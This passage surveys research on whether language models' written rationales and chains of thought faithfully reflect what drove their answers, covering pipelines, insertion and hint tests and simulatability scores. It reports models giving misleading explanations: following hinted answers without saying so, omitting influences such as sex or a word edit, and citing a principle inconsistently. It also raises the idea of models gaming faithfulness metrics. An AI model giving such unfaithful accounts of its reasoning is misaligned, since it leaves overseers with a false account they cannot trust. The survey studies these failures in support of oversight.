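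By 2020 a single pretrained model could both predict a label and write an explanation for it. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) started from T5, a Google model that takes text as input and produces text as output for every task. They put the word "explain" before the input and trained the model to write the label followed by the explanation, for example "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". This joint output, with the label first, required no change to the network or the loss.

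Their largest model, with 11 billion parameters, reached 92.3% accuracy on e-SNLI. Crowd workers judged that 90% of its explanations supported the predicted label, compared with 78% of the human explanations in the dataset. On CoS-E, the figures were 30% for the model and 16% for the human explanations, mostly because that dataset's explanations are poor.

T5 needed few examples to learn to write explanations. With 100 human explanations instead of about 550,000, it beat the earlier e-SNLI models on BLEU. Highlighting was harder to learn. On Movie Reviews, the overlap between its highlights and human ones fell to nearly zero as the number of annotated reviews was reduced toward 100. Presumably, T5 could already write plausible explanations before this training, which mainly taught it when to write one.

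Narang and colleagues warn that such a model might make up its explanation. They have good reason to, because the training objective rewards the model for reproducing what a person wrote about the gold label and doesn't measure whether the explanation matches how the model reached its own label.

### The case against the pipeline

A pipeline seems to address that warning, since its predictor can use only the rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether this works for written rationales, using 220-million-parameter versions of T5. The pipeline needed two of these models, one to write the rationale and one to predict the label from it. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

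| What produces the label | e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 | CoS-E 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, with no rationale | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |
| Joint output | 90.81 | 64.84 | 55.61 |
| Pipeline | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |
| Human rationale alone | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Human rationale and input | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |

On CoS-E, the pipeline did more than ten points worse than joint output, with twice as many parameters. Wiegreffe and colleagues give two reasons.

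One problem is that the first model has to write a rationale without being told what it should explain. They point out that a text may have annotations for several tasks, such as identifying word senses and working out whom pronouns refer to. A model given only the text would write the same rationale for every task. Even with a single task, the model has to work out the answer implicitly in order to justify it, though nobody has trained it to predict answers.

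To test this, they gave the predictor rationales from the joint model instead. Its accuracy rose from 53.47% to 62.00% on CoS-E 1.0, from 45.45% to 53.15% on version 1.11, and from 89.11% to 90.52% on e-SNLI. Rationales from a model trained on labels are therefore more informative about the correct label, but not necessarily about the model, because a rationale that accurately explains a wrong prediction lowers the predictor's accuracy. With these rationales, the predictor was also nearly as accurate as the joint model itself (62.00% and 64.84% on CoS-E 1.0), as one would expect if the rationales mostly restate the label the joint model has just written.

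*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* supports the first reason with a different measure. On both datasets, explanations written for a particular label helped an observer predict the model's answers more than explanations written without one. One of the paper's designs writes a separate explanation for every possible answer, and a classifier then chooses among them. Each explanation has a label to justify without committing the system to that label, but the design has to write more explanations as the number of possible answers grows.

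Wiegreffe and colleagues also object that even a good written rationale may not be enough without the input. In the hamburger example, the predictor would have to choose an answer from only the sentence about a good time, though its writer expected the reader to know the question. They compared predictors that read only human rationales with predictors that also read the input. Those without the input scored 12.21 points lower on CoS-E 1.11, 5.58 lower on CoS-E 1.0 and 1.05 lower on e-SNLI.

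The figure of 12.21 probably overstates the problem. According to *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, about a fifth of the explanations in the later version of CoS-E are duplicates unrelated to their questions. A predictor that reads only an unrelated sentence has to guess among five answers and will be right about 20% of the time, but it can be right about 62% of the time if it also sees the question. That 42-point difference on a fifth of the questions would account for roughly 8 of the 12.21 points. The result for version 1.0 is more trustworthy, and Rajani and colleagues had found nearly the same loss there with BERT (89.8% against 84.5%).

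The loss on e-SNLI is small because Camburu and colleagues asked for explanations that make sense on their own. Even so, "A woman is a person" correctly explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". A predictor given only that explanation has no basis for choosing between the two labels.

Poor rationales seem to lower accuracy on CoS-E more than missing context does. Human rationales alone gave 84.84% accuracy on version 1.0, well above the 69.16% the model reached from the question itself, so a pipeline with rationales this good would not have lost accuracy. But the people who wrote them knew the answer and often included it, so no model can be expected to match them just by writing better prose.

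### Sufficiency as a standard for written reasons

The sufficiency test favors the wrong written rationales. "The answer is have fun" would pass even though it explains nothing, while the sentence about hamburgers and a good time may fail because it relies on the question. A rationale can supply the fact missing from the input and still be insufficient alone, since the label depends on both the rationale and the input.

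Comprehensiveness has no direct equivalent either. Sun notes that researchers cannot remove a written explanation from the input to see what changes, because it was never part of the input. They can delete the input words it mentions, but this doesn't test the knowledge the explanation adds. For example, deleting "hamburger" doesn't test whether the model relied on the idea that people enjoy eating with friends.

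Sufficiency is still a reasonable requirement when the label should follow from the rationale alone, as with a complete proof or a calculation that repeats its starting numbers. Most written rationales are better judged by what they add for someone who also has the input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes one such standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

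A pipeline's guarantee also doesn't establish that a written rationale is faithful. A model that writes freely can state the label and leave out its reasons, whereas a selector can pass on the label only through the words it selects.

### A pipeline trained on answers

Later work suggests that pipelines can do well if the rationale writer learns from whether the answer is correct. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a chain of thought and then answer without seeing the question. The reward was higher when the chain of thought made the correct answer more probable. A comparison model had the same training but could see the question when answering.

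| Task | Accuracy, question hidden | Accuracy, question visible |
|---|---|---|
| Adding fifteen numbers | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic stories) | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 55.5% | 68.7% |

This training removes the first of Wiegreffe and colleagues' objections, because the model that writes the rationale now learns what the rationale is for. It also weakens the second, since the model can learn to copy into the rationale whatever it will need from the question. On the addition task, the model went from listing the numbers with a wrong total to adding them one at a time. The second objection still partly applies on MMLU, where a chain of thought had to fit into 150 tokens. That may be too few to restate a long question with its answer choices and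 also reason about it.

Viteri and colleagues also found that other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, could use the chains of thought for GSM8K. This is good evidence that the chains aren't written in a private code, but the model could still work out the answer early and write it down in plain English. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer, not that it mirrors the model's internal computation.

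### Where the comparison with chain of thought breaks down

An ordinary chain of thought follows the explain-then-predict order, and the question is still visible to the model when it answers. When a user asks for an explanation after the answer, the order is predict-then-explain, as in WT5, so the old warnings about that order apply directly.

The comparison is weaker for chain of thought, partly because researchers introduced it mainly to make answers more accurate, and on hard problems it often does. Camburu and colleagues' 2018 networks imitated human explanations and lost accuracy when they explained first. A model that needs intermediate steps to reach its answer is more likely to rely on them than those networks were to rely on their explanations.

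The other difference is that the order of the text may no longer match the order of the computation. In the 2018 pipeline, the network that chose the label did not receive the sentence pair, so it needed the explanation to choose a label. In a modern language model, the same network processes the question, writes the reasoning and gives the answer, and it may compute the answer before it writes any of the reasoning.

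Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early answers in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict each model's final yes-or-no answer from its internal activity just before the reasoning began. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC was at least 0.99 in every model for judging whether a social interaction is acceptable, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction. Reasoning also tended to help most on deduction, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, for example, from 65.4% to 89.6%.

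A probe can predict a model's answer before that answer is fixed, for instance by detecting features of the question that usually lead to "yes". Cox and colleagues therefore also pushed the models' internal activity along the direction the probe had found. This changed answers more often than equally large pushes in random directions, and the models sometimes supported their new answers with false claims, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But the pushing continued while the models wrote their reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the answer was fixed beforehand.

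Misleading reasoning can change a model's early answer, even on questions where the model doesn't need a chain of thought. On questions about anachronisms, where the probe was almost perfect, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis rarely changed the answer, but replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, also report early decisions in reasoning models. They could predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had produced any reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) found the reverse in a model that chooses actions. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe still predicted the decision no better than a text-only baseline (an AUC of at most 0.68), but its AUC jumped to 0.976 at the end. The jump may partly reflect a conclusion the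 model had just written down, but the low earlier scores are evidence against an early decision.

The position of an explanation in the output is therefore a poor guide to its role. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) deliberately trained a model to write plausible reasoning before repeating a correct answer given in the prompt. The text has the explain-then-predict order, although the model had the answer from the start.

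## Does a written rationale name what drove the answer?

Whether an explanation comes before or after the answer doesn't reliably show whether it influenced the answer, so researchers have looked for tests that work in either case. They can disturb the input and see whether the answer and the rationale get worse together, or add something to the input that changes the answer and check whether the rationale mentions it.

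### Do the label and the rationale fail together?

Wiegreffe and colleagues took the first approach with the joint T5 models that had outperformed their pipelines. A network of that size might learn to label questions and to imitate human explanations as separate skills, in which case the explanations would reveal nothing about the labels. To look for a link, they added noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ² to the vector of every input word, and gradually raised σ². If some amount of noise ruined the labels but left the rationales intact, or the reverse, the two could not be closely linked.

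One way to score the quality of a set of rationales is to take the accuracy of a predictor that reads both the question and the rationale, then subtract the accuracy of a predictor that reads only the question.

On CoS-E 1.0, labels and rationales were both stable up to a variance of 15 and had degraded sharply by 20. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, T5 kept answering "have fun" up to 15, with explanations such as "eating a hamburger with friends is fun." At 20 it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". At 30 it only repeated "a indigestion". Results on the other two datasets were similar.

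This is an easy standard to meet, because two unrelated programs that read the same text will both fail once noise makes it unreadable. Even without noise, the rationales scored −6.21 for quality on CoS-E 1.0, meaning that they lowered accuracy, whereas human rationales scored 21.26.

The other test compares which input words matter to each output. If l_k is the score that T5 gives to the k-th token it writes, and x_i is the vector of input word i, the word's importance to the label is

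a_i = Σ_k ‖∂l_k/∂x_i‖₁, for k in the label

and its importance to the rationale is the same sum over the tokens of the rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues removed the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that mattered most to the label, retrained the model on what was left, and measured how far the quality of its rationales fell. They also did the reverse. On all three datasets, each kind of removal did more damage than removing random words, so the words that matter to one output tend to matter to the other.

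A faithful model should pass both tests, but so could a model that answers and explains using two separate skills. "Hamburger" and "friends" carry most of the question's meaning, so they would matter both to a program that picks answers and to an unrelated program that writes sentences about the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore present the tests as necessary conditions for faithfulness, not proof of it. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, also object that the tests don't make clear how similar the two breakdowns must be.

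A recent variant of the word-importance test takes the weights from a different model. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) trained simple linear classifiers, listed the words in each text that counted most for and against a label, and searched for them in explanations by the language model DeepSeek-R1. When R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more of the supporting words and fewer of the opposing ones than when it was wrong. But removing the supporting words from news articles left R1 84.75% accurate, compared with 85.37% after removing random words. R1 could evidently classify the articles well without them, so a match shows that its explanation cites good evidence, which is all Patil claims, but not that this evidence drove R1's answer.

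### Can the quality score be trusted?

The noise test is only as good as the metric it uses to score rationales. In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) proposed three requirements for such metrics. A rationale that only states the model's predicted label should get the highest score, since nothing could be more consistent with that label. Reversing the rationale's meaning should change its score, but rewording it should not. The score of the rationale that states the label should not depend on the model's accuracy.

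Wiegreffe and colleagues' score did well on the second requirement and badly on the others. On e-SNLI, the stated label scored −1.70 on average. Scores also differed by 20 to 28 points between questions the model got right and those it got wrong. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the observers, the models that predict the answer with and without the rationale. These had learned so much in earlier training that it obscured the rationale's contribution. With observers trained from scratch to predict the model's labels, the stated label scored 54.77 on e-SNLI, and the gap between right and wrong answers shrank to between 2 and 6 points.

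Some of that improvement probably occurs because an observer that starts with lower accuracy has more room to improve. The same thing happened with people. Five annotators tried to predict a model's answers to 50 CoS-E questions, first in plain English and then in a cipher that turned "hello" into "ifmmp", which kept them from using their own knowledge. Seeing the model's label raised their accuracy by 51.6 points in English and 71.6 points in cipher.

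Chan and colleagues acknowledge that, under the first requirement, a bare statement of the answer gets the highest score, and they recommend that researchers look beyond consistency between rationale and label. Such a statement also passes the sufficiency test.

### Explanations that contradict each other

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, changed the input in order to catch a model contradicting itself. They attacked the e-SNLI pipeline from 2018 in four steps:

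1. They trained a network to work backwards, from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis.
2. They took an explanation that the pipeline had written and generated statements that conflict with it, either by deleting "not" or by moving its content into a phrase typical of another label.
3. The backwards network turned each conflicting statement into a hypothesis that might provoke it.
4. They gave the pipeline the same premise with the new hypothesis and checked whether it wrote one of the conflicting statements.

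One premise describes a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the pipeline predicted "entailment" with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted "contradiction" with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The attack started from 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct pairs of conflicting explanations. In a sample of 100, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine cases, or 4.5% of the test set. The researchers had found none when they searched by hand. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (2023) describes a faster attack that finds more conflicts.

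A conflict between two explanations doesn't show that either is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that answers two questions about the same photograph, and explains one answer by the presence of a dog and the other by its absence. The model may have detected the dog while processing one question and missed it while processing the other. In the snowboarding case, the absurd explanation is in a sense true, because the pipeline's second network received only that sentence when it chose the label. The attack identifies unreliable models, but it can't show whether a model reasoned badly or misreported its reasoning.

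### Words that flip the answer and go unmentioned

The insertion test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) gets closer to what drove a model's answer. The test adds a word or short phrase to the input. If the addition changes the prediction, a faithful explanation of the new prediction should mention the added text.

In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that "Not all men are tall." When the hypothesis became "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is reasonable, since the suit is black. But its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the color.

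The study tested four designs built on T5, some with separate models for the label and the explanation, and the ranges in the table cover all four. Some insertions came from a trained editor, and others were random adjectives and adverbs. In ComVE, the third dataset in the table, the model has to find which of two sentences defies common sense.

| Dataset | Texts where some insertion changed the label | Of those, texts where the explanation omitted it | Share of all texts |
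|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

No design was consistently the most faithful. Atanasova and colleagues searched only for the exact inserted words, but one of them read 800 explanations and found none that paraphrased the insertion.

The last column does not estimate how often these models explain themselves falsely, because the researchers tried up to 16 insertions per method on each text and needed only one failure, and many of the altered texts read oddly, such as "Nobody ardently hates paying taxes". An insertion may also redirect the model to another part of the text, which the explanation then correctly cites. Atanasova and colleagues consider this rare but did not check. Even then, the explanation is at least incomplete, because it leaves out the insertion that changed the answer.

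They also built new inputs from the explanations. When asked whether "Giraffes have long necks" or "Monkeys have long necks" defies common sense, one model chose the monkey sentence and gave the reason "Monkeys have short necks." The researchers then replaced the giraffe sentence with that explanation, and the model chose the explanation as the absurd sentence, because "Monkeys have long necks." On ComVE, between 23% and 40% of explanations failed in this way. On e-SNLI, 8% to 10% of all texts failed, but the researchers could build a new input for fewer than half of the texts, so the rate among those they could test was about one in five. This is a sufficiency test for written reasons, and like other sufficiency tests, it can fail a good reason that needs the original input beside it.

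### From a yes-or-no test to a correlation

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) identifies two flaws in the insertion test. A model could pass every time by copying the whole input as its explanation. The test also doesn't measure how much a label's probability changes, so an insertion that moves it from 49% to 51% can count as decisive, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not count at all.

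Their version measures how far the probabilities move. If P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of label y before and after the insertion, the impact is

½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|

The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the inserted word's impact and whether the explanation mentions that word. A model can't score well by mentioning every inserted word, because a high score requires it to mention influential words more often than words with little impact.

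A follow-up paper, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), includes an example whose premise is that an older man sweeps the ground while another person enters a building. The hypothesis is "An older man is outdoors". The open model Qwen 2.5 72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8% and "entailment" 0.2%, and explained that he could be sweeping inside a building. The researchers then changed "building" to "greyish building". "Entailment" rose to 93.8% and "neutral" fell to 6.1%, so the impact was ½ × (0.936 + 0.937) ≈ 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. The model now explained that the man is sweeping the ground, "which implies he is outdoors."

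The explanation sounds fine on its own, but the man was also sweeping in the first version, where the model treated that fact as inconclusive. Sweeping can't account for the change. The building's colour can, perhaps because it suggested a view from outside, but the explanation doesn't mention it. A reader who saw only the second explanation would have no reason to suspect that the colour mattered.

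The 2024 experiments used Llama 2 models, which answered first and explained afterwards in the results below.

| Dataset | Decisive insertions omitted, 7B | Decisive insertions omitted, 70B | Correlation, 7B | Correlation, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 32.5% | 29.3% | 0.245 | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 30.4% | 24.1% | 0.047 | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 81.3% | 70.0% | 0.040 | 0.172 |

The correlation shows that the ECQA explanations are nearly uninformative, even though they score best of the three on the older measure. They repeat most of the question whatever it contains. When asked where "a callous person" might play the guitar at a birthday party, the 70B model still answered "house", and used the phrase "callous person" six times in its explanation. Explaining before answering did not reliably help, since it lowered the correlation on e-SNLI and raised it on ComVE for all three sizes of model.

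The correlation also has a flaw, which the 2025 study identifies. Suppose a model's explanations mention 80% of the insertions that change its answer and 20% of those that don't. If both kinds are equally common, the correlation is 0.60. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer, and at that rate the same behaviour gives a correlation of about 0.17. The score therefore depends on the insertions as well as the model, and it favours terse explanations when few insertions change the answer.

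Siegel and colleagues replaced it with a measure that doesn't depend on how common decisive and harmless insertions are. They prompt the model for explanations of different lengths, plot the share of decisive insertions mentioned against the share of harmless ones, and take the area under the curve. Chance gives 0.5, and the model in the example would get 0.8. Across 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters, larger and more accurate models scored higher on every measure. But all the tasks tested common sense, which gives a capable model no incentive to misreport. The measures also only check whether the inserted word appears in the explanation, so a model trained to score well could learn to list adjectives.

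### Hints and edited reasoning

Oana-Maria Camburu co-authored e-SNLI, the search for contradictions, the insertion test and both graded versions, so these tests come directly from rationale research. Their purpose has since changed, and Siegel and colleagues present their 2024 test as a contribution to overseeing advanced AI, because people could check faithful explanations for signs of racial bias, deception or power-seeking. They credit the idea to Tamera Lanham, who in 2022 proposed making language models "think out loud" so that people could supervise their reasoning.

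That proposal depends on whether the reasoning matters to the answer, which Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 by altering a model's chain of thought. According to Parcalabescu and Frank, the team cut the chain short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded the beginning, or replaced the chain with dots. If a model writes that 1 × 2 × 3 = 8 after such a change and still answers 6, its answer was not based on what it wrote.

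Siegel and colleagues call a rationale causally faithful if the answer depends on the written reasoning. Explanatory faithfulness only requires the text to describe the decision correctly, so an explanation written afterwards can have it too. Neither kind guarantees the other. A model may not use a correct chain of thought because it can do the sum without one. Altering the text then leaves the answer unchanged, which shows that the text was unnecessary but not that it was false. An answer may also depend on text whose words the model uses differently from how readers understand them.

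Hint tests are closer to the insertion test, but researchers insert a suggestion. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added remarks such as "Suggested answer is (A)", or gave worked examples in which the answer was always A. If the hint changed the model's answer and the chain of thought didn't mention it, they counted the reasoning as unfaithful. In Parcalabescu and Frank's illustration, a model correctly works out 3! as 6, but when the hint is added it reasons "3! = 3" and picks the suggested answer. Anthropic found the same behaviour when it examined Claude's internal workings, where Claude sometimes worked backwards from a hint. Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise what swayed it, and so shouldn't be expected to report it. The objection has some force for a pattern like "always A", but little for a suggestion written into the question. For oversight, it hardly matters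 whether the model recognised the influence, because the reader gets a false account either way.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran these tests side by side on 11 open models. For four of these models, the table shows the percentage of 100 e-SNLI examples that counted as faithful under each test.

| Test | Llama 2 13B chat | Mistral 7B chat | Falcon 40B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 47 | 60 | 29 | 58 |
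| Hints | 35 | 47 | 21 | 100 |
| Reasoning cut short | 42 | 32 | 46 | 0 |
| Reasoning replaced with dots | 48 | 38 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistake added | 38 | 26 | 52 | 0 |
| Reasoning reworded | 54 | 59 | 51 | 100 |

Falcon is the least faithful of the four models under hints and the most faithful when its reasoning contains a mistake. GPT-2's scores help explain why the tests disagree. GPT-2 was barely better than chance at the task and hardly ever changed its answer, so it passes every test in which a faithful model should keep its answer and fails every test in which a faithful model should change it. Neither result is evidence about its explanations. The other models differ in how easily any edit changes their answers, so their scores probably include some of the same effect. Each task has at most 100 examples and results vary widely between repeated runs, so small differences in the table mean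 little.

### Concepts, and the models of 2026

People usually worry less about the effect of a single adjective than about whether an applicant's sex or a patient's age affected a decision. Matton and colleagues (2025) therefore compare the concepts an explanation presents as important with those that change the model's answer when altered. Siegel and colleagues cite a study that applied a similar comparison to hiring, loans and university admissions. In that study, eight leading models' explanations omitted the influence of gender, race and religion, and also of less expected traits, such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of an applicant's writing.

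*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticizes most of these designs because random words make text unnatural and altering one concept at a time misses how concepts combine. Applying Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer records produced some medically impossible patients, so the paper instead uses pairs of real records that differ in at most two features.

They also argue that hint tests stop working as models improve. A model that ignores bad suggestions has no influence to conceal, so the tests have almost nothing left to measure. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admits to having no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness." The argument is convincing for crude hints on questions the model can answer, but less so for questions at the limit of its ability or judgements with no correct answer.

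One of their own cases shows that the older idea still works on such judgements. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a "principle of not taking active measures", since the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, although the principle it had cited required continuing straight both times. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The researchers took one answer per question, so chance could explain a single reversal, but it is less likely to explain two models reversing in the same direction.

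The researchers conclude, however, that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features that matter most to the task. Social bias was not the usual pattern. The researchers looked for features that, when changed, made explanations more likely to mislead all five of the other models that tried to predict the next answer. In income predictions, changing education raised that risk by about 40% and changing occupation raised it by about 25%, while changing sex, race or age made no difference. Stronger models have since replaced all of those in the study.

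Studies disagree on whether larger models explain their answers better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* finds that explanations improve with size among small open models but not among the leading commercial ones, and reports that Matton and colleagues found larger models doing worse. Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend. Siegel and colleagues found steady improvement with size, but this may be specific to common-sense tasks and to tests that insert words.

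### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank's main objection is that all of these tests only compare one output with another, not with the process inside the model. A model might compute its answers and its explanations in entirely separate parts of the network and still keep the two consistent, for instance because it learned both from people who are consistent. It might even have learned to appear consistent while concealing something. In their view, the tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

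Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that needs no edits. It uses Shapley values to calculate how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, scales each set, and takes the cosine of the angle between them. If three words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation, the result is 0.21/0.46 ≈ 0.46, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On e-SNLI, none of the 11 models averaged above 0.18. The measure is a finer form of Wiegreffe and colleagues' word-importance test, and Parcalabescu and Frank concede that it too measures only self-consistency.

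Siegel and colleagues reply that an intervention does reveal something about the process. If adding "greyish" changes the probabilities, the model's decision depended on that word in that context, whatever the internal mechanism, and an explanation may or may not reflect that dependence. They add that looking inside a model can also mislead. One method that searched a model's internal activity for what it "knows" to be true often found unrelated features instead.

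The reply works when an explanation fails the insertion test by leaving out a known influence. It is weaker when an explanation passes, since a model may mention "joyous" horses simply because the word is striking. It also doesn't cover the search for contradictions, which compares explanations only with each other. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows why the difference matters in practice. The researchers trained small models to explain whether an image is persuasive. The explanations came to agree better with the models' decisions, but this improvement traded off against how much the decisions responded when the researchers edited the visual evidence cited in the explanations.

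Edited models like those in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* could help show which faithfulness tests to trust, whether the explanation is written before or after the answer, but only when the reasons are simple enough to edit into a model.

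## Does a written rationale help an observer predict the model?

Researchers can also judge a rationale by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answer. If the rationale describes how the model reached its answer, reading it should make the observer's prediction more accurate. Researchers call this predictability "simulatability" and the observer, who may be a person or another model, the "simulator".

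It is hard to judge written rationales by whether they help an observer predict the model's answer, because a rationale can simply state that answer. For example, anyone who reads "The answer is have fun" can predict the answer "have fun". In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Peter Hase and three colleagues proposed a score that controls for this kind of leakage.

### Separating help from leakage

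The simulator predicts each output three times: from the input alone, from the rationale alone, and from both together. If it succeeds from the rationale alone, the rationale counts as leaking. Let c be 1 when a prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, with x as the input and z as the rationale. The gain from one rationale is

gain = c(x, z) − c(x)

which can be 1, 0 or −1. The score averages the gains separately for leaking and non-leaking rationales, then gives the two averages equal weight:

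LAS = ½ × (average gain if leaking) + ½ × (average gain if not leaking)

Suppose that 80 of 100 rationales leak.

| Rationales | Cases | Right without the rationale | Right with it | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 70 | 76 | +7.5 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 82 | 86 | +4 points |

The rationales raise overall accuracy by 4 points. But the adjusted score is ½ × (7.5 − 10) = −1.25, because the rationales that don't give away the answer mislead the simulator more often than they help it.

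Hase's team didn't want to penalize every rationale that names the answer, because good ones often do. For example, one question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and a model justified "exhaustion" by writing that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." This leaks the answer but also gives a reason for it. The adjustment treats such a rationale the same as a bare statement of the answer, since both fall into the leaking group and both raise accuracy there. It only keeps that group from counting for more than half of the score.

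### What the score found

The main simulator was a version of T5 with 220 million parameters. During training, the researchers randomly hid either the input or the rationale, so that it learned to predict from the input alone, the rationale alone, or both. They tested it on SNLI, with the e-SNLI explanations, and on CommonsenseQA, the source of the questions in CoS-E. The table also gives the simulator's accuracy with both input and rationale, and the rationales' BLEU overlap with human explanations.

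| Who writes the rationale, and how | SNLI: LAS | SNLI: accuracy | SNLI: BLEU | CommonsenseQA: LAS | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | CommonsenseQA: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 | 98.4 | – | 14.73 | 90.1 | – |
| One model, without conditioning on its label | −15.83 | 93.7 | 19.5 | −7.07 | 81.1 | 6.3 |
| One model, for the label it chose | 4.34 | 99.97 | 19.4 | −1.31 | 92.3 | 5.4 |
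| Explain-then-predict | 0.55 | 93.9 | 20.0 | 3.76 | 82.2 | 7.1 |
| One rationale per possible answer, then predict | 6.74 | 99.8 | 20.9 | 10.32 | 88.5 | 7.1 |

In the first row, the simulator predicts the labels that people gave, so 4.31 and 14.73 measure how well people's rationales explain people's answers.

The four designs have nearly the same BLEU scores on SNLI, but their adjusted scores differ by more than 22 points. Accuracy is also misleading. On CommonsenseQA, the simulator was most accurate with rationales that a model wrote for its own chosen label, even compared with human rationales, but the adjusted score for the model's rationales is slightly negative.

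Hase's team concluded that explanations from the design in the last row roughly match human ones. That conclusion is shaky on SNLI, because about 97% of the human explanations leak and the remaining 3% determine half of the score. When the researchers retrained everything from two other random starting points, the score for human explanations was 1.68 and 5.34. When they used RoBERTa, another pretrained model, as the simulator, it was −1.09. The human score on CommonsenseQA varied much less, from 14.73 to 16.16 across the three runs.

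### Checking the simulator against people

A small language model may not use rationales as a person would, so three of the researchers played the simulator themselves on 600 examples. Their judgments about leakage matched T5's in 78% of cases, and most of the mismatches were leaks that T5 had missed. Agreement was lower on whether a rationale helped. Of the 159 rationales that helped T5, only 50 helped the person. The others usually didn't help because the person could already predict the answer from the input. Of the 85 that misled T5, 23 misled the person. The rank correlation between the human and T5 results was 0.53 for leakage and 0.29 for the gain from a rationale. An automatic score of this kind is therefore better for comparing large sets of rationales than for judging a single one.

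The team also asked crowd workers to rate from 1 to 5 how well each rationale explained the choice of answer. The ratings did not follow the adjusted scores. The best predictor of a rating was whether T5 could get the answer from the rationale alone. This was associated with ratings 0.21 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 points higher on SNLI, even though the team had told workers to give low ratings to rationales that only repeated the answer. These effects are small, and they don't prove that leakage fooled anyone, since good explanations tend to leak. But a developer who selects rationales by their ratings may be selecting partly for leakage.

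### Measuring what a rationale adds

Two later scores try to discount the answer itself. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each rationale with a vacuous one that merely joins the question to its answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." If b is the vacuous rationale, r the real one and y the label,

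REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

where two separately trained models supply the probabilities. If the label's probability is 0.60 given only the vacuous rationale and 0.90 once the real one is added, the score is log(0.90/0.60) ≈ 0.41. A rationale that adds nothing scores zero, and one that points to another label scores below zero.

On ECQA, vacuous rationales scored low on REV but high on LAS and on the similar metric that Wiegreffe and colleagues had used. Of the three metrics, only REV ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as crowd workers did.

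But b already contains the answer. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, point out that if a model can read the label off b, the real rationale has almost nothing left to add. This matters most when every question has the same possible answers, such as true and false. Their alternative works in three steps:

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. An attribution method then finds the words it relies on. Such a model is too weak to follow an argument, so these words are likely to be leaks.
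2. A second model rewrites only those words, producing one version of the rationale for each possible label. "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False", while the facts around it stay the same.
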